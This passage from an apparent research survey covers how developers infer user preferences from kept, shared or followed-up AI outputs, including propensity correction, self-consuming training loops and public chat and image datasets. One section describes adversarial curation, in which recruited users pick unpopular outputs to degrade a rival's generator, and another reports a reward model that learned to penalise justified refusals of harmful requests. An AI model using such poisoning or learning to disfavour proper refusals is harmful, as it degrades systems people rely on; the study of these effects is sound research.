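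r · p_s = r′ · p′_s and r · p_t = r′ · p′_t, so p′_s/p_s = r/r′ = p′_t/p_t.

The two models therefore differ by the same factor in both positions. If the graph is connected, this factor extends along its lines to every position, so the models differ only in scale and rank all results in the same order. If the graph has separate parts, doubling relevance in one part and halving the examination probabilities there leaves the predicted clicks unchanged, as long as no probability exceeds one.

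With C in second place, users would click it 80% of the time if it were relevant to all of them and 40% of the time if it were relevant to half.

Chen and colleagues simulated a log whose graph had two disconnected parts and trained three joint methods on it, including dual learning and a two-tower model. All three predicted the click rates almost perfectly, but the correlation between estimated and true relevance was only 0.58 to 0.83. Connecting the parts with a swap raised the correlation to 0.98 to 1.00. A close fit to the log therefore doesn't show that the estimated preferences are right.

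Disconnected graphs also occur in practice. When Chen and colleagues treated both position and type of result as influences on whether users examine a result in TianGong-ST, a large log of real web searches, the graph had 20,704 points in 2,900 separate parts. In two standard ranking datasets, position alone gave a connected graph, but adding random context types could disconnect it, with as few as 20 types in one dataset and 200 in the other. A developer who adds more influences to make the propensity model realistic can therefore make preferences impossible to recover.

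If new experiments are impractical, Chen and colleagues suggest joining the disconnected parts of the graph by assuming that similar positions are equally likely to be examined. In a simulation with 5,000 context types, this raised ranking quality on new Yahoo queries only from 0.741 to 0.745, so a disconnected graph doesn't always lower ranking quality much.

### Similar items in place of identical ones

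A generator rarely produces the same output twice. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) prove in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that similar items can also link positions if the model predicts relevance from features and its predictions change smoothly. Suppose result E is almost identical to B and appears in third place, where users click it 32% of the time. B is relevant to 80% of users, so E should be relevant to about 80% as well. Users must then examine third place about 40% of the time, which means C is relevant to nearly everyone.

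Hager and colleagues state the theorem for two-tower models, which add a relevance score and a position score. Such a model can raise every relevance score at one position and lower the position score by the same amount. If two positions contain items whose features are a distance d apart, the shifts at those positions can differ by at most 2Ld, where L limits how fast the relevance score can change. With L = 2 and d = 0.05, the shifts differ by at most 0.2 on the log-odds scale. As d shrinks, this result approaches the exact result of Chen and colleagues.

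The theorem held in simulations based on data from the Bing search engine. Even when each query always produced the same ranking, models that used features recovered the effect of position, because similar documents appeared at different ranks for different queries. A model with a separate relevance number for each document could not do this until the simulation moved documents between positions. The conditions were favourable, though, because there were a million simulated sessions and the models had the same form as the simulated users.

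Real data are harder to handle. The more features a model has, the less likely two items are to be close on all of them, and a deep network can give very different scores to nearly identical items. Hager and colleagues suggest using fewer features and simpler models when no randomised data are available, but they warn that an oversimplified model will misrepresent what people like. Extra influences on the propensity also multiply the points that need linking, so five positions, three content types and two kinds of device give 30 combinations.

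### Why position helps and image type does not

Both theorems assume that one set of features affects preference and another affects only the propensity. Position comes close to meeting this condition, because moving an image from one corner of a grid to another hardly changes whether people like it. Image type does not meet it. If the points of the graph are "portrait" and "diagram", no image belongs to both, so the two points are not connected. A model can then double the estimated liking for diagrams and halve their propensity, which turns the alternative explanation's 30% and 40% into the true 60% and 20%.

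A developer cannot separate liking from keeping by hiding the image type from the preference model and linking portraits and diagrams through features they share, such as colour and sharpness. The model would have to assign the same chance of being liked to a portrait and a diagram with similar colours and sharpness, so it would attribute the whole difference in keeping to the propensity. This gives a definite answer only by assuming that people have no preference between the types, which is what the developer wanted to test.

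Linking the positions doesn't solve this problem either, because it corrects only for exposure.

### Behaviour that weights cannot correct

Oosterhuis also examines which kinds of clicking the standard corrections can handle. IPS and its affine extension assign one number to each click and another to each missing click, depending on how the engine displayed the result, and then average them. The expected average is therefore a linear function of the click rate. Oosterhuis proves that such a method can be unbiased for any way of displaying results only if the click rate is itself a linear function of relevance, with a slope and intercept that don't depend on the item's own relevance.

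Choosing one image from a grid breaks this rule. Under the Luce rule, an image's chance of being chosen is its appeal divided by the total appeal of the grid. If the other three images have a total appeal of 1, an image with an appeal of 0.25 has a 20% chance, one with 0.5 has a 33% chance, and one with 1 has a 50% chance. A straight line through the first two points would reach 60% at an appeal of 1. Knowing exactly how often people look at each corner of the grid wouldn't help, because the slope depends on the appeal of the image the developer is trying to judge.

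Click models avoid this limit because they fit the whole log with a description of behaviour that can include a choice among several images. But Oosterhuis found no general guarantee that they recover the right preferences. Even with unlimited data, they do so only if no other preferences fit the log as well as the true ones, which depends on both the model and how the product collected its data.

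A method can also assume the problem away. Oosterhuis examines a ranking method that assumes that, at each position, the click rate is a fixed multiple of relevance and the non-click rate is a fixed multiple of irrelevance. Suppose the click rate at one position is half the relevance. Results with relevance of 80% and 40% then go unclicked 60% and 80% of the time, which is 3 times and 1.33 times their irrelevance (20% and 60%), so the second multiple is not fixed. Both multiples can be fixed for results of different relevance only if both equal 1, which means that clicks were unbiased to begin with.

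### Changing how easily people can keep things

The case for experiments comes from causal reasoning. In an ordinary log, the type of image affects both how much people like it and their propensity to keep what they like, so a difference in keeping rates could come from either. If the developer makes keeping easier for a random group of people, their tastes stay the same on average, and any change in the record comes from their propensity to keep.

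Suppose a randomly chosen group can save images for free and keeps 36% of portraits and 45% of diagrams. If they still keep only what they like, people must like at least 45% of diagrams. This rules out the alternative explanation, in which they like 30%. It doesn't prove that they prefer diagrams, because they could like anywhere from 36% to 100% of portraits. Free saving could also lead people to keep images they don't care about, and then 45% would be too high a minimum.

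Experiments can be small if developers choose them well. Chen and colleagues show that a graph in K separate parts needs only K − 1 swaps to connect it, although each swap has to run long enough to measure its click rate. They also calculate which swaps give precise answers fastest. If users click an item at rates q₁ and q₂ in two positions, the number of displays needed is proportional to

1/q₁ + 1/q₂ − 2.

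This is 2.5 for an item with click rates of 50% and 40% and 68 for one with rates of 5% and 2%, so the second item needs about 27 times as many displays. In simulations, choosing swaps by this formula gave much more stable results than choosing them at random.

### Comparing outputs from the same batch

An image generator that returns four images for each prompt offers useful evidence without an experiment, provided that the log includes the images the user left. Many influences on keeping apply to the whole batch, such as whether the user needs a picture at all or has run out of credits. Let v be an image's appeal, g any influence on keeping that is specific to that image, and s the influences common to the batch. Under the Luce rule, if a user keeps one image, the chance that it is image i is

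s·g_i·v_i / (s·g₁·v₁ + s·g₂·v₂ + s·g₃·v₃ + s·g₄·v₄) = g_i·v_i / (g₁·v₁ + g₂·v₂ + g₃·v₃ + g₄·v₄).

The common factor s cancels. If the four images are also equally useful and equally easy to keep, g cancels too, and only appeal remains.

Suppose four images have appeals of 4, 2, 1 and 1. Users who need a profile picture keep an image from 80% of batches, so they keep these four at rates of 40%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Users who are only experimenting keep one from 8% of batches, so their rates are 4%, 2%, 1% and 1%. The rates differ tenfold, but the most appealing image accounts for half of the kept images in both groups.

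The method compares only images that appear together. If every batch contains either four portraits or four diagrams, it can rank images within each type but can't show which type people prefer. A mixed batch would allow a direct comparison, but g would no longer cancel, because people have more use for the portraits. In the running example, this would overstate the appeal of portraits relative to diagrams by a factor of 2.5.

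This limitation matters less for training than for measuring taste, because training on pairs of responses to the same prompt requires only their ranking. A log that stores the rejected candidates is therefore much more useful than one with the same number of kept outputs but no rejected ones.

### A small set of ratings

Ratings can supply the comparison between types that batches lack. Suppose the developer asks people to rate 100 randomly chosen portraits and 100 randomly chosen diagrams, and they like 40 of the portraits and 60 of the diagrams. The difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, so chance would rarely produce it if people preferred portraits. Dividing the keeping rates by these estimated liking rates gives propensities of 0.20/0.40 = 50% for portraits and 0.12/0.60 = 20% for diagrams. The developer can then use these propensities to correct the rest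 of the log, however large it is, as long as the propensity doesn't vary much within each type.

Each type needs its own ratings. The developer has to choose which outputs people rate, because people who volunteer ratings may do so mainly when they feel strongly. A small sample also annoys users less. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that frequent requests for feedback can make users less satisfied.

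### Follow-up messages as a second signal

Another kind of behaviour can help if it reveals dislike. Suppose people complain about a quarter of the images they dislike, whatever the type. Under the true explanation, they complain about 15% of portraits and 10% of diagrams; under the alternative, 12.5% and 17.5%. A record of complaints would therefore show which explanation is right. This works only if people are about equally ready to complain about disliked images of both types, which is the SCAR assumption applied to complaints.

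In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They had a language model classify 10,000 of these messages, and it labeled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. This is nearly the opposite of a record of kept outputs, which contains approval and no complaints.

To build the full dataset, Peng and colleagues sorted responses into explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Positive engagement includes relevant follow-up questions, although people may also ask these because an answer was unclear. They recovered about 12,000 more positive cases from neutral messages that appeared near praise on the same topic, and discarded the other neutral messages. They then trained models on the remaining 186,000 responses to predict the other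 four categories as an ordered scale.

The larger, 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether superficial features such as style and length sway a reward model's scores. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, the larger model scored 86.0% and the best conventional model scored 95.1%. Peng and colleagues also used the larger model to choose pairs of responses for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model to make the better response in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. This raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six tests from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when a conventional reward model chose the pairs.

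These results show that follow-up messages contain useful information about quality but have biases of their own. Users often complained when a chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. When they trained a smaller model without this correction, its accuracy at preferring proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless requests rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The model had learned that users dislike refusals, but the complaints did not show when a refusal was justified.

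### Mouse and eye movements

People who write nothing still scroll and read. Chang and colleagues tracked paid workers' reading by mouse and webcam and tested whether those movements predict which of two responses a worker prefers. The movements show how long someone spent on each response and how far they read, which helps establish what they saw. Many of the measurements compare the two responses directly, so influences common to both, such as a worker's usual reading speed, partly cancel.

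On 695 side-by-side comparisons, a model given only the text predicted the worker's choice 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that used the mouse and eye measurements was right 64% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 63% without the eye data and 61% without the mouse data. The mouse data helped most with long responses, because workers had to scroll to read them.

The improvement from 55% to 64% is probably overstated. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%.

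Chang and colleagues then used the predicted choices to train eight small language models with a form of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. Another language model scored the responses from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone improved the average score by 0.12, compared with 0.35 for predictions that added mouse data and 0.19 for those that added both mouse and eye data. Training on the workers' own choices improved it by only 0.11, but those choices had no confidence measure, so that training used ordinary DPO.

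In a small check with human judges, covering 30 prompts and one of the eight models, training on text-based predictions lowered the average score by 0.41, and training on predictions that used both mouse and eye data raised it by 0.38. The language model had scored both training methods as equally large improvements, which is a reason for caution about the main results.

The method also depends on explicit ratings. A long reading time could mean that a person approved of a response or was confused by it, and the method learned from the workers' stated choices that it usually means approval. A company could collect such choices from a small group and apply the resulting model to everyone else's mouse movements, but those movements may mean something different when people don't have to judge what they read.

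## The view that training on kept outputs is enough

The methods so far all estimate what people like from what they kept. A developer may not need that estimate, because the aim is often a model whose outputs people like more. On this view, the developer can train the next model directly on the kept outputs, without estimating propensities or rewards.

The approach requires only kept outputs, so it works on data such as JourneyDB, from which nobody can calculate keeping rates. It also happens without anyone planning it, because people post the generated images they picked, and developers later collect them from the web as training data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that repeated training on kept outputs optimises people's preferences, provided that people choose by appeal alone.

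### How selection changes the next model

Each round of the loop has three steps:

1. The generator produces K candidates independently.
2. A person keeps one of them by the Luce rule, so each candidate's chance is proportional to its appeal, v(x) = exp(r(x)).
3. The developer trains the next generator on the kept outputs.

Let p_t(x) be the probability that the generator in round t produces x. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training makes the next generator reproduce the distribution of kept outputs exactly. An output x can be any one of the K candidates, and each place contributes equally to its chance of being the kept one. This gives

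p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · H(x), where H(x) = average of K·v(x) / [v(x) + v(x₁) + … + v(x_{K−1})],

and the average runs over the other K − 1 candidates. H(x) is the factor by which x becomes more or less common. It is always below K, so choosing from four images can't make any image more than four times as common in one round. As K grows, H(x) approaches v(x) divided by the average appeal.

For example, suppose half of a generator's images are sharp, with an appeal of 4, and half are blurred, with an appeal of 1. After one round, sharp images make up 65% of the output if people choose between two candidates, 74% if they choose among four, and 80% if they choose among very many.

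In the large-K limit, t rounds multiply the original probability of x by exp(t·r(x)), apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training with a reward model usually maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the new model has moved from the original. The solution similarly multiplies each original probability by exp(r(x)/β). Running the loop for t rounds is therefore equivalent to using a reward model with β = 1/t, although the developer never sees a reward or a rejected output.

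### Why appeal rises and diversity falls

A kept output is, on average, more appealing than the batch it came from. In a batch with appeals of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the average is 2, but the expected appeal of the kept output is 2.75. For any batch, the difference is

Σ(vᵢ − vⱼ)² / (K · Σvᵢ),

where the top sum covers every pair of candidates. This is never negative, and it is zero only if all the candidates are equally appealing. From this, Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average appeal by at least

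[(K − 1)/K] · Var(v)/v_max,

where Var(v) is the variance of appeal before the round and v_max is the highest appeal available from the original generator. The average keeps rising while appeal varies, and over many rounds it converges to v_max.

The variance must then shrink to zero, so the loop loses diversity. If the original generator sometimes produces outputs with the highest appeal, the loop converges to those outputs in their original proportions. Two styles that tie for the highest appeal both survive, but a style that people like slightly less disappears. The loop also can't introduce anything that the original generator never produced.

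Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, show that this end point is unstable. A tiny change in the rewards can break a tie and eliminate a style that would otherwise have survived.

### Mixing in real data

Developers can limit the loss of diversity by adding real data in every round. If m is the share of real data, the update becomes

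p_{t+1}(x) = m · p_real(x) + (1 − m) · p_t(x) · H(x).

No kind of output can now fall below m times its frequency in the real data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, if the loop starts from the real distribution, the average appeal still rises above its starting value. They also prove a limit on how far the model can drift if m exceeds (K − 1)/K. With four candidates, this requires more than 75% real data. At 80%, no output can become more than four times as common as in the real data.

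Under the same condition, Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a single distribution whatever model it starts from. With four candidates and 80% real data, the distance to that distribution shrinks by at least a fifth each round. For finite K, it is an open question whether the loop always converges with less real data.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory with simulated choosers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They began with a generator trained on the dataset's 50,000 training images. In each round it produced 50,000 new images, and the choosers kept 2,500 for retraining. A classifier with 92.39% accuracy supplied the rewards.

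In the first experiment, the reward was 5 times the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane. This was a very strong preference, since an image with a probability of 1 had exp(5), or about 148, times the appeal of one with a probability of 0. Within ten rounds, the generator's output had collapsed to airplanes.

The second experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence, whichever class it chose. This reward didn't explicitly favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. The average reward rose, as did precision, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones. But the mix of classes became increasingly uneven, which was the main reason a standard measure of the distance between the generated and real distributions got worse. The loop could therefore reduce diversity without making individual images worse.

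When two-thirds of the training data were real, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off. These results support the theory for a known reward, but no people took part, so they don't show whether people keep images according to how much they like them.

### What the loop maximises when propensities differ

As noted earlier, influences common to a whole batch cancel in the Luce rule, but a propensity that differs between candidates does not. If people choose in proportion to appeal times propensity, the choice weight is

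exp(r(x)) · e(x) = exp(r(x) + log e(x)).

The derivation is the same as before, with r(x) + log e(x) in place of r(x). In the large-K limit, t rounds multiply the original probability of x by exp(t·[r(x) + log e(x)]), and the loop converges to the outputs for which r(x) + log e(x) is highest. The model thus learns how readily people share an output as well as how much they like it, and being 2.7 times as easy to share has the same effect as one extra point of reward.

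Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result. They add a random term, ε(x), to the reward to represent differences between people. With many candidates and no real data, the loop maximises exp(r(x)) times the average of exp(ε(x)), even if ε depends on the output. The result above is the special case where ε(x) = log e(x).

A developer who knew the propensities could remove the extra term with inverse propensity scoring (IPS), but finding the propensities requires the measurements this approach was meant to avoid.

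### Portraits and diagrams over five rounds

In the running example, the chance of liking can replace appeal. The chance of liking times propensity is 0.20 for portraits and 0.12 for diagrams, so each round multiplies the ratio of portraits to diagrams by 5/3. The table compares what happens if people continue to select at the same rates with what would happen if the propensities were equal.

| Rounds | Portraits, actual propensities | Portraits, equal propensities |
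|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 40% |
| 2 | 74% | 31% |
| 5 | 93% | 12% |

People like diagrams more than portraits, but the loop replaces nearly all the diagrams with portraits. The share of all images that people like therefore falls from 50% to 41%.

This calculation understates what the loop can do because it treats all portraits alike and all diagrams alike. A real generator can also learn which portraits people keep. The earlier breakdown of the example separated well-lit portraits and clear diagrams, all of which people like, from the less successful images of each type. If the loop can select among these four groups, the share of images that people like rises from 50% to 82% after one round and to nearly 100% after five, but by then about 98% of the images are well-lit portraits. That would satisfy a developer who only wants people to like each image, but not people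 who want diagrams.

Real data limit the shift towards portraits but don't reverse it. If real images, split evenly between portraits and diagrams, make up half of each training set, the simpler version of the loop settles at 61% portraits. If they make up 80%, it settles at 53%.

### People with different tastes

The loop's effect on diversity depends on how people disagree. Suppose everyone gives landscapes an appeal of 4, while half give abstract images an 8 and half give them a 1. The average for abstract images is 4.5, so under Zhao and colleagues' formula, abstract images eventually replace landscapes.

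Their model, however, draws the random term separately for each candidate, as if a different person judged each image in the batch. If one person judges the whole batch, and the batch is large, the loop settles at one-sixth abstract images and five-sixths landscapes. When abstract images become rare, the people who prefer them pick them about twice as often as they appear, so these images don't disappear. Disagreement can therefore preserve some diversity. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes deliberately creating this effect by alternating between conflicting rewards during retraining.

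### Deliberately bad choices

Some people may want to damage the model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that recruits users to pick unpopular outputs on a rival's platform. Let φ be the share of choices made by these attackers and ṽ the appeal that guides them. In the large-K limit, one round changes the average appeal to ordinary users by

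(1 − φ) · Var(v)/mean(v) + φ · Cov(v, ṽ)/mean(ṽ).

The first part is the improvement from ordinary users. The second depends on the covariance between the two groups' choices. Appeal still rises if attackers tend to favour what ordinary users like, but it falls if attackers favour the opposite strongly enough.

Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who scored the classes from 10 for airplanes down to 1 for trucks. They then reversed 20% of the recorded comparisons. With randomly chosen reversals, the generator still produced a reasonable share of the favourite classes, although results varied widely between runs. With reversals chosen to do the most damage, it produced mainly the three least-liked classes. In a one-round test, the average reward was 6.36 without an attack and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five targeted attacks. An even mix of classes would score 5.5, so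 the attacks cancelled most or all of the improvement over that baseline.

Adding real data moved the generator back towards the real mix of classes but not towards the classes that users preferred.

### Models that train on each other's outputs

Generated data on the web come from many models. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two models that train on each other's outputs as well as their own. They prove that the pair settles at a stable point if both training sets contain enough real data. But giving one model more human-selected data can make its final outputs less appealing, which can't happen in Ferbach and colleagues' single-model loop.

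For example, suppose people care only about the clarity of a model's writing. Selection raises the first model's clarity by 1 but lowers its level of detail by 2, an average change of −0.5. A second model learns from this writing, and its outputs then pass 80% of the average change back to both traits of the first model. Successive rounds change each trait by −0.4, −0.32 and so on, for a total of −2, so the first model's clarity ends up 1 point lower than without selection.

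The paper's numerical example has the same kind of reversal, but its feedback is so strong that repeated training would move the models away from the stable point. A simulation in the paper avoids this problem and shows that more selection for one model improved the other model's reward when the link between them was weak and reduced it when the link was strong. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) extends this line of work to networks of models.

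### Preferences that follow the model

The results so far assume that tastes stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let people gradually come to prefer what they see. The reward for an output is w_t · f(x), where f(x) lists its features and w_t says how much people value each one. After every round,

w_{t+1} = (1 − d) · w_t + d · (average features of the new model's outputs),

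where d is the speed of the drift. In the running example, high propensity would first make portraits more common, and people would then come to like them more. A survey after several rounds might find that people prefer portraits, even though they preferred diagrams at the start.

Without real data, training can reach a stable end point where the model produces only one output and people's preferences match that output. Any output can play this role. Wei and colleagues prove that an output with a large enough initial advantage will take over, a result they call winner lock-in. The proof requires a very large advantage. If outputs share no features, the winner must already make up more than 87.5% of what the model produces, and people's preferences must already be close to matching it.

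Enough real data lead instead to one end point, whatever the starting model and preferences. If η is the share of generated data, the condition is

η · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1, with L_p = 2e^{2τ}(2 + e^{2τ}) and L_w = 2τe^{4τ},

where τ measures how sharply people distinguish between outputs. This is a very strict requirement. For τ = 1, at least 99.7% of the data must be real. For τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, generated data must make up less than one part in ten billion.

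In practice, much less real data was enough. Wei and colleagues ran a CIFAR-10 generator for 20 rounds, keeping 5,000 of 10,000 images each round. With no real data, an initial preference for airplanes raised their share of the output from about 10% to over 95%, while an initial preference for cats led cats to dominate instead. When 90% of the training data were real, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

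These runs provide little evidence about drifting preferences, because d was only 0.01. After 20 rounds, about 82% of the weight on the initial preference remained, and a fixed preference for airplanes would also have led to a collapse. Varying d mainly changed how fast preferences moved, and the collapse still happened.

The choice of real data also matters. In a further test, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output, and they assigned these images a higher collection cost. An even mix of real images missed the target when it made up 50% of the training data and met it at 80%. A mix chosen by their algorithm met the target with 33% real data and cost about a third less than the successful even mix.

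### Published writing as evidence of preference

People's own writing can also serve as a record of what they chose to share. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, treat published text as evidence of the answers its authors would prefer. Their method, PUGC, does not train a model to imitate the text. It has four steps:

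1. A language model turns a published text into a question that a reader might ask. For example, a post in favour of cooking steak in a cast-iron pan becomes a question about the best way to cook steak.
2. The same model discards questions that the text doesn't answer.
3. The model being trained writes several answers to each remaining question, and a judge model scores them with the original text as a reference.
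4. The best and worst answers form a pair for DPO.

Both outputs in a pair answer the same question, so comparing them doesn't favor popular topics over unpopular ones, though popular topics still supply more of the questions.

Tan and colleagues used PUGC with about 60,000 texts to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote itself. After an adjustment for answer length, the trained model won 35.93% of comparisons. The original model won 17.11%, and a version trained with DPO on questions from UltraFeedback won 26.56%.

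About half of the 9-point lead over UltraFeedback came from using the published text as a reference. Without it, the win rate was 31.12%, so the new questions were useful by themselves. Using a random text as the reference lowered the rate to 16.74%, which is good evidence that the content of the matching text matters. The choice of judge also mattered, since a different reward model gave only 16.12% even with the correct texts.

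It is less clear whether the improvement came from authors' preferences. A relevant text also contains facts that help a judge recognise a correct answer, whether or not its author preferred that answer. Besides people's posts, the collection included encyclopedia articles, code and existing chatbot training data, and another language model had already selected the texts for quality. PUGC also did not improve performance in mathematics, coding or reasoning, which Tan and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of suitable published texts and partly to the judge's weakness in those subjects.

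## Which assumptions hold for generated outputs shared online

The methods described so far depend on assumptions about why an output enters the record, some of which are much more likely to hold inside a product than on the open web. When people upscale an image or accept a line of code, the company can log the candidates they didn't choose. When they post an image or a chat, people who see the post can't see the alternatives.

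### The available records

Midjourney provides the largest public records of what users kept inside a product. The 693,528 prompts that Don-Yehiya and colleagues gathered date from early 2023. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) uses 2.84 million records collected from Midjourney's public channels over 16 days in October and November 2023, including 536,014 upscaled images. *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI* (Torricelli, Martino and colleagues, 2024) compares two other services. Pick-a-Pic, a website that shows people pairs of images and asks which they prefer, logged 992 users in January 2023. DiffusionDB holds the prompts and images of 10,177 users of the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, but does not record which images they kept.

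For *TWIGMA*, Chen and Zou (2023) searched Twitter for 19 hashtags such as #aiart and collected 805,650 images from 623,707 tweets posted between January 2021 and March 2023.

Shared chats come mainly from ShareGPT, a browser extension that let people publish a ChatGPT conversation with one click, and from links that people shared to their conversations. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (Deng, Zhao and Huang, 2023) analysed 87,957 ShareGPT conversations, and *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations with five chatbots from shared links. *WILDCHAT* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a useful contrast because its users did not pick out individual conversations to publish. It offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to the release of their logs, and obtained 1,039,785 conversations. Generated text that people paste into articles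 or emails is harder to study, because usually nothing marks it as generated.

The best test of most of these assumptions would compare what the same people generated, liked and posted. No published study appears to have made even the simpler comparison between outputs people posted and those they did not. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing? (2026)* uses the kind of log such a study would need, a record of image requests to Google's Gemini, but the log does not show whether users shared images elsewhere. The evidence below therefore mostly compares different groups of people using different products.

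### Whether people liked what they kept

This assumption mostly holds for images kept inside a product. McCormack and colleagues reason that people upscale an image only if it interests them, perhaps because it comes close to what they intended. Besides the joke upscales described earlier, Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention another exception, users who want to record how they arrived at an image. They did not count how often either occurs.

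A shared chat is weaker evidence that the person liked a particular answer. A link publishes the whole conversation, which averages 4.62 turns in ShareChat, and doesn't show which answer the person liked, if any. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, had a language model classify how users replied to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 30.3% of 250,523 exchanges in ShareChat, compared with 25.2% of 118,121 in WildChat. If people mainly shared chats in which every answer satisfied them, the ShareChat rate would probably be lower. But the ShareChat conversations were about twice as long and came from several chatbots. Someone who disputes an answer may also share the chat because the chatbot then corrected itself.

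Yan and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the chatbots had achieved what users wanted. The share of goals rated fully met ranged from 67% for Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, to 88% for Claude. People therefore seem to share a fair number of conversations that left something unresolved. The model's ratings matched those of human judges 87% of the time, so rating errors could account for much of Claude's shortfall but probably not Perplexity's.

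Some users who shared ChatGPT conversations by link may not have known that their chats would stay public, according to Slashdot's summary of a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 such conversations. A person who sends a link to one colleague may only want help with a bad answer.

The assumption that people publicly post the outputs they prefer is reasonable for a picture that someone presents as their art, but doubtful for a chat. None of these datasets records why people posted, so nobody can count how many posts were jokes or complaints.

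### Whether liked items are equally likely to enter the record

The assumption that labeled examples are selected completely at random (SCAR) fails for public posting. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to sort conversations by task. They found much higher proportions of explanation, information retrieval and code generation in a random sample of 1,000 ShareGPT conversations than in WildChat, and attributed the difference to people choosing which conversations to share.

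Sexual and offensive content differs even more. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' turns in WildChat but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, as Zhao, Ren and colleagues report. Most of the flagged turns in WildChat were sexual. Suppose that WildChat showed what people ask in private and ShareGPT showed what they publish. The publishing rate for flagged turns, relative to other turns, would then be

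(0.0016/0.9984) / (0.0605/0.9395) ≈ 0.025,

or about one-fortieth. In ShareChat, however, the tool flagged 2.9% of users' turns, and the same calculation gives 0.46, or nearly half. Both figures point in the same direction, but they differ by a factor of almost 19, so neither is usable as a propensity. They also mix how much people like such content with how readily they publish it.

Chen and Zou found that TWIGMA, a dataset of generated images from Twitter, overlaps substantially with DiffusionDB but also has a distinct group of images, often sexual and in styles such as anime, that DiffusionDB lacks. The cause may be the choice of generator, since some generators block such images and TWIGMA covers many generators. Even so, people seem to hold back sexual content when they share chats, and a developer who assumed the same of images could correct the Twitter data in the wrong direction.

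Inside a product, SCAR holds in some settings, mainly among images from the same batch. It may not hold across images made for different purposes. McCormack and colleagues found many prompts for colouring books, which people need to save before they can print them. Someone generating fantasy scenes for fun may enjoy an image just as much but have no use for a larger copy.

### Whether every liked item could enter the record

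Positivity holds inside a product for nearly every output that users see, since they can upscale any image in a grid or copy any answer. It fails for outputs that the product never displays and for accounts whose data the company does not collect.

The positivity assumption fails for public posting. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat conversations, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that almost 15% mentioned a sensitive topic, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Some users had pasted in business emails about prices under negotiation. An employee who likes a chatbot's draft reply to such an email usually can't publish it. Routine uses have the same problem. Willison (2024) summarises a Washington Post analysis of 458 WildChat queries, of which 18% asked for homework help and 15% concerned work or business. Students have an obvious reason not to post homework help, and few people would think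 of posting a tidied-up spreadsheet formula.

People do sometimes share sensitive content, though, so its propensity is not always zero. Mireshghallah and colleagues found a similar mix of names, addresses and other identifying details in ShareGPT and WildChat. *chatgpt usage*, a set of notes on the Washington Post's study of shared chats, mentions that users often revealed highly personal information. For such content, positivity may hold in theory but help little in practice, because the few people who publish it would get very large weights.

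Datasets of shared outputs also miss some items that people did share. Yan and colleagues found shared links by searching the Internet Archive, so ShareChat could include only chats whose links someone had archived. About 10% of the Twitter images that Chen and Zou looked for were unavailable because users or the platform had removed the tweets.

### Whether recorded features explain the propensity

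This is SAR. An unrecorded influence does little harm if it is unrelated to what people like. Influences such as audience and reputation cause problems because they affect both what people make and what they are willing to show.

In *Reimagining Personal Data* (2025), for example, people received generated images based on their own data, such as their listening history. One participant said these images suited Instagram because "everyone wants a bit of attention", while an ambiguous picture doesn't reveal too much. How likely this person is to post an image depends on how much followers could guess from it. A dataset of posted images doesn't include what those followers already know. This is only one person's account, but it describes a motive that no public dataset records.

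Platform rules are easier to account for than audience and reputation, because a researcher can look up what a site banned on a given date. Audience and reputation still affect what people post, so SAR fails for public posting.

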